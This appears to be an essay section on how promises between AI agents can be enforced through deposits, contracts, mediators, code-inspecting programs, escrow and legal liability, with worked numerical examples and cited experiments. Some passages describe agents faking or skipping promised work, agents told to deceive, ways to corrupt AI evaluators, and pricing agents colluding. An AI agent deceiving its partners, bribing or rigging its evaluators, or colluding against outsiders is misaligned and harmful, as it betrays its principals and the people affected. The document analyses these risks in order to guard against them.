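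Deposits also have to grow with what an agent could gain by stealing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles other people's money. A better reputation brings it more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. Suppose the agent handles 100 in a period and can either earn a fee of 10 or steal 60. Starting again under a new name costs it 10, and tying up a deposit costs it 5 per cent of the deposit. By the paper's formula, theft is no longer more profitable than honest work in that period once the deposit reaches (60 − 10 − 10)/0.95, or about 42. If a new name is free, the figure rises to about 53. This threshold ignores the value of future business, which would lower it, and the expense of doing honest work well, which would raise it. It also assumes that a thief always loses the deposit.

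With a standing deposit, an agent doesn't have to post a new one for every trade. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, each agent deposits 1,000 units when it registers and gets them back only if it leaves with no work pending. It also puts up smaller stakes, and by default loses 50 units if it fails to submit proof of its work in time. But a standing deposit can cover only a limited number of promises. An agent that owed 400 favours costing 3 units each would save 1,200 units by breaking all of them, which is more than its deposit, so the operator would have to track what each agent owed.

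### Contracts

The hospital could instead sign a contract to pay the laboratory if it does not do the check. Any payment above 3 gives the hospital a reason to do the check, but a payment of 10, the check's value to the laboratory, is better because the hospital will then do the check whenever it costs less than 10 and pay when an emergency makes it cost more. The laboratory is equally well off either way and does not have to decide whether the emergency was real.

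*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) tested contracts among agents that learn by trial and error. Agents proposed payments that depended on what each of them did, and any agent could veto a proposal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. The same fine would make cooperating the best choice in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player did. A lone defector would keep 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Its victim would end with 1.5 instead of nothing, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too.

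Language models can also write such contracts. In *CoopEval*, where contracts and mediators worked much better than reputation, each model proposed terms, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect. But the experimenters' software monitored every action and made every payment, so the results show how well models can agree on terms when enforcement is perfect. Some models gained more from the contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent.

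Contracts have to be specific, which is difficult for the reason Weingast and Marshall gave about bills that change before they pass. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract prescribing what everyone must do has to cover every combination of actions in every situation. A contract that only transfers payments is easier to write, but somebody still has to find out whether the data check took place and collect the money.

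### Mediators

A mediator acts for both sides. The hospital and the laboratory could each give the cluster's scheduling program control of their processor time. The program would then move 200 hours to the forecast on Monday and use the hospital's allowance to run the data check on Friday.

The mediators in *CoopEval* followed a plan that everyone could read in advance, and they knew which players had delegated to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If the other player does not delegate, the player gets the same either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and neither player has to trust the other.

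Both have to trust the mediator. They must also be unable to withdraw, or the hospital could take back control on Wednesday, once its forecast is finished. Like a committee's veto, a mediator protects the bargain by controlling what happens next, so nobody has to punish a breach. The hospital does give up some control over its own computing, and it may have to reveal its plans. But in the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, one agent serving everybody did more than twice as well as separate agents.

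### Programs that read each other

Programs can sometimes inspect each other's code, whereas people cannot inspect each other's intentions. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program to a shared computer instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other before it acts. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

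If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even though there is no second round and nobody has a reputation. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that the players could produce by choosing separately, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could limit it to.

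The rule is fragile because it compares text. If two programmers write the same rule with different spacing, their programs will defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) discusses two ways round this. One is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs do cooperate, even though each proof seems to depend on the other. But it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

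The other way is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other might never stop, so Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 10 per cent, a pair of these programs runs nine nested simulations on average, and the chain always ends in cooperation. A player who defects against such a program gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

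Simulation takes more computation when there are more players. In a three-player game, each simulation starts two more with 90 per cent probability, so the number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Their programs are certain to finish, but when the chance of stopping is small, their average running time is infinite unless the programmer modifies them. For agents built on language models, each simulation would also mean paying for another run of the model.

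A language model could read the other program and judge whether it would cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

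Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, and rewrite them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round, and after that the agents relied more on what they had learned from earlier play. In simulated competition between agents with different instructions, either a population told to avoid deception or one told to deceive could sustain itself in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both.

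The laboratory would face a harder problem than the players in these models. The weights of the hospital's agent determine much of its behaviour, and nobody can read them as a set of rules. The hospital could also show the laboratory one program on Monday and run another on Friday. Tennenholtz's players avoid this because the shared computer runs the same programs that it compared. The hospital could do something similar by placing a short program on a machine it cannot alter, to run the data check on Friday using reserved hours. The laboratory could read that program easily, but it would have to trust whoever runs the machine.

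### When nobody can verify delivery

The next table assumes that the laboratory cannot tell a real data check from an invented one.

| Arrangement | What somebody must verify | Main cost | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Each part, before the next begins | Repeated inspection | No |
| Simultaneous exchange | That each item is what its owner promised | Both favours must be ready together | No |
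| Deposit | That a breach occurred | Money tied up | No |
| Contract | The conduct that triggers a payment | Writing the terms and collecting payment | No |
| Mediator | That the mediator follows its published plan | Loss of control and privacy | Yes, if the mediator does the check itself |
| Code-reading programs | That the program on display is the one that runs | Disclosure and computing time | Yes, if nobody can change the program |

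Mediators and programs that read each other's code can still enforce exchanges because both sides can inspect the arrangement beforehand instead of judging the result afterwards. In practice, this means trusting the operator of the scheduler or the machine instead of the hospital. That helps if the operator has less to gain from cheating than the hospital does.

Hiring an expert to judge the result also shifts trust to the expert. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, lists ways to corrupt such an evaluator. A service provider can bribe it, secretly run it, fill the pool of evaluators with false identities, or get a dishonest one assigned to the job. Remedies include choosing a committee of evaluators at random and requiring evaluators to post deposits. If skipping the check saves the hospital 3, it can offer up to 3 for a false approval. An evaluator with a deposit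 *E* and a chance *q* of exposure will refuse if *qE* is more than 3, the same condition that the hospital's own deposit had to meet.

It may be easier to choose a favour that people can verify. The hospital could repay the 200 hours in hours, which the cluster's log would record. Or the laboratory could plant five errors in the survey data and give the operator a sealed list of them. An agent that never opened the file would find none, and one that read a random half would find all five only about 3 per cent of the time. A deposit slightly above 3 would then deter the agent from skipping the check.

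### Experiments, proposals and working systems

Most of the work on these arrangements for AI agents consists of either experiments that use points or designs that are not yet in wide use. Payments are further ahead. Gatta and colleagues report that since May 2025 a protocol called x402 has let programs pay for data, computing and other services within an ordinary web request.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) reports that in most current deployments the user pays the fee in advance and bears the risk that the agent will fail. It proposes an open standard for holding payments, posting collateral, filing claims and reimbursing users.

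Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the work is done, is also developing. *SoK* describes a payment protocol, AP2, that supports holding funds until both sides confirm completion, and another, ACP, that adds an agent to assess the work. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, sets out the same sequence for blockchains: the client funds a task, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator releases or refunds the money. The ERC-8004 design included a registry for independent checks of agents' work, which would help others observe whether agents had done what they agreed to do, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains they studied up to May 2026.

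These systems handle money, not favours, and money can make an IOU unnecessary. If the hospital's agent could buy 200 hours on Monday, it would owe nothing on Friday. Favours would still matter where users are forbidden to sell their allowances or where an agent has no budget.

### Suing the principal

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that courts cannot settle disputes between agents, because nobody can sue an agent, and that escrow programs should replace courts. But the laboratory could sue the hospital if the hospital is legally responsible for what its agent agreed to.

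Liability works like a deposit, except that the hospital pays only after its agent fails to deliver. It ties up no money, but the laboratory has to know who the principal is, and the principal has to have assets that a court can reach. The hospital also remains liable if it forbids its agent to deliver, even though the agent is then excused.

The laboratory would still have to prove the promise and the breach. A signed IOU would prove the promise, unless the hospital replied that its agent had no authority to sign. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol, would make it easier to establish whether the agent had that authority. Each action has to pass a fixed series of tests, such as limits on single payments and on the total budget, and anything that fails goes to a person for approval. Both agents then sign the agreement. To establish the breach, a court would have to determine whether anyone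 had read the data, and it would be no better at this than the laboratory.

Lawsuits are also too expensive for small favours. If a claim costs 100 to pursue, the laboratory will not sue over a check worth 10, and the hospital knows this. The agreement that every user signs when joining the cluster could provide a cheaper remedy. A clause could make each principal responsible for its agents' signed promises and let the operator deduct unpaid debts from the principal's next allowance of hours. Liability in court would then matter mainly for large debts and for users who leave the cluster.

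### Who pays when agents keep their promises

All these arrangements help the people who trade, but Riker and Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that trading may not help the group. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) sets out their example, in which three voters decide six bills by majority. The table gives each bill's value to each voter if it passes.

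| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | Bill 5 | Bill 6 | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter B | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter C | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Two voters favour each bill, so without trading, all six pass and everyone gets 2. But B would give up bill 1 to defeat bill 2, and C would give up bill 2 to defeat bill 1. They exchange votes and both bills fail. A and B then do the same with bills 3 and 4, and A and C with bills 5 and 6.

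| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After B and C trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After A and B trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After A and C trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade gives each partner 2 and leaves the third voter 6 worse off. Nobody can default, because the voters hand over their actual votes, yet all three end up worse off than if they could not have traded. This is more striking than the excess road repairs in Buchanan and Tullock's township, because no voter gains overall.

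Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient and improves on simple majority voting only under strong assumptions. Larger agreements can sometimes avoid the inefficiency. If groups of any size may trade, there is always a sequence of trades that ends in a stable result in which no voter could do better without another doing worse. But other sequences may never end. In the example, all three voters would agree to hand the votes back, after which B and C could trade again.

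Whoever packages the deals can also do harm. Casella and Macé describe work by Câmara and Eguia on an agenda setter who can split issues and combine the parts into bills. Suppose each of three voters has a project worth 3 to him and −2 to each of the others. The agenda setter writes a bill for each pair of voters, containing half of each of their projects. Each bill passes because it gives both of them 0.5, but the third voter loses 2. Once all three bills pass, every voter ends up with −1. A mediator that designs bargains for a group of AI agents could do the same.

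Trades between agents can hurt outsiders in the same way. Suppose the laboratory's unused hours normally go into a common pool, from which the observatory and the insurer would each gain 8. If the laboratory trades those hours to the hospital instead, and the two traders gain 7 each, the four users together lose 2. The traders still have no reason to stop.

The outsider may be the agent's own principal. If the hospital judges its agent only on the forecast, the agent may promise a data check that costs another department 12 in return for hours worth 10. Breaking the promise would have saved the hospital 2 overall, but with a deposit at stake, it has to do the check or pay. Limits on what an agent may promise, like those in *AESP*, are therefore as important as enforcing its promises.

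Commitments by sellers can raise the prices buyers pay. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites two 1986 analyses in which promises to match a competitor's price can lead every seller to charge what a monopolist would. Suppose two shops buy a product for 4 and share 100 customers, who will pay up to 10. At a price of 10, each shop earns 50 × 6, or 300. A shop that cuts its price to 9 takes all the customers and earns 500. But if each has promised to match the other's cuts, they still share the customers, and the shop that cuts first earns only 250, so both keep charging 10.

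Pricing agents could follow such a rule within seconds, and they could check that a rival's program contained it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma to model collusion and found that programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. Deposits and code may also enforce bargains that a court would refuse to enforce, such as price-fixing agreements.

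There is also a strong case for making promises reliable. Without some way of relying on them, Archer and Boyd each lose 7, and so do the hospital and the laboratory. Even Casella and Macé note that when each voter has a project worth more to him than all the other projects cost him, everyone gains if all the projects pass together. The harm in their examples is particular to voting, because a vote also decides matters for people outside the bargain. When two agents exchange only what belongs to their own principals, with their principals' consent, the trade is much closer to ordinary commerce, where reliable contracts do far more good than harm.

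Vote trading is therefore a poor guide to private favours between agents, but a good guide to trades in anything others share, such as a common pool, a market price or a vote. The cluster's operator could reasonably hold a deposit for a data check that the hospital covers from its own allowance, but refuse to hold one for the hospital's vote on how to divide next year's hours.
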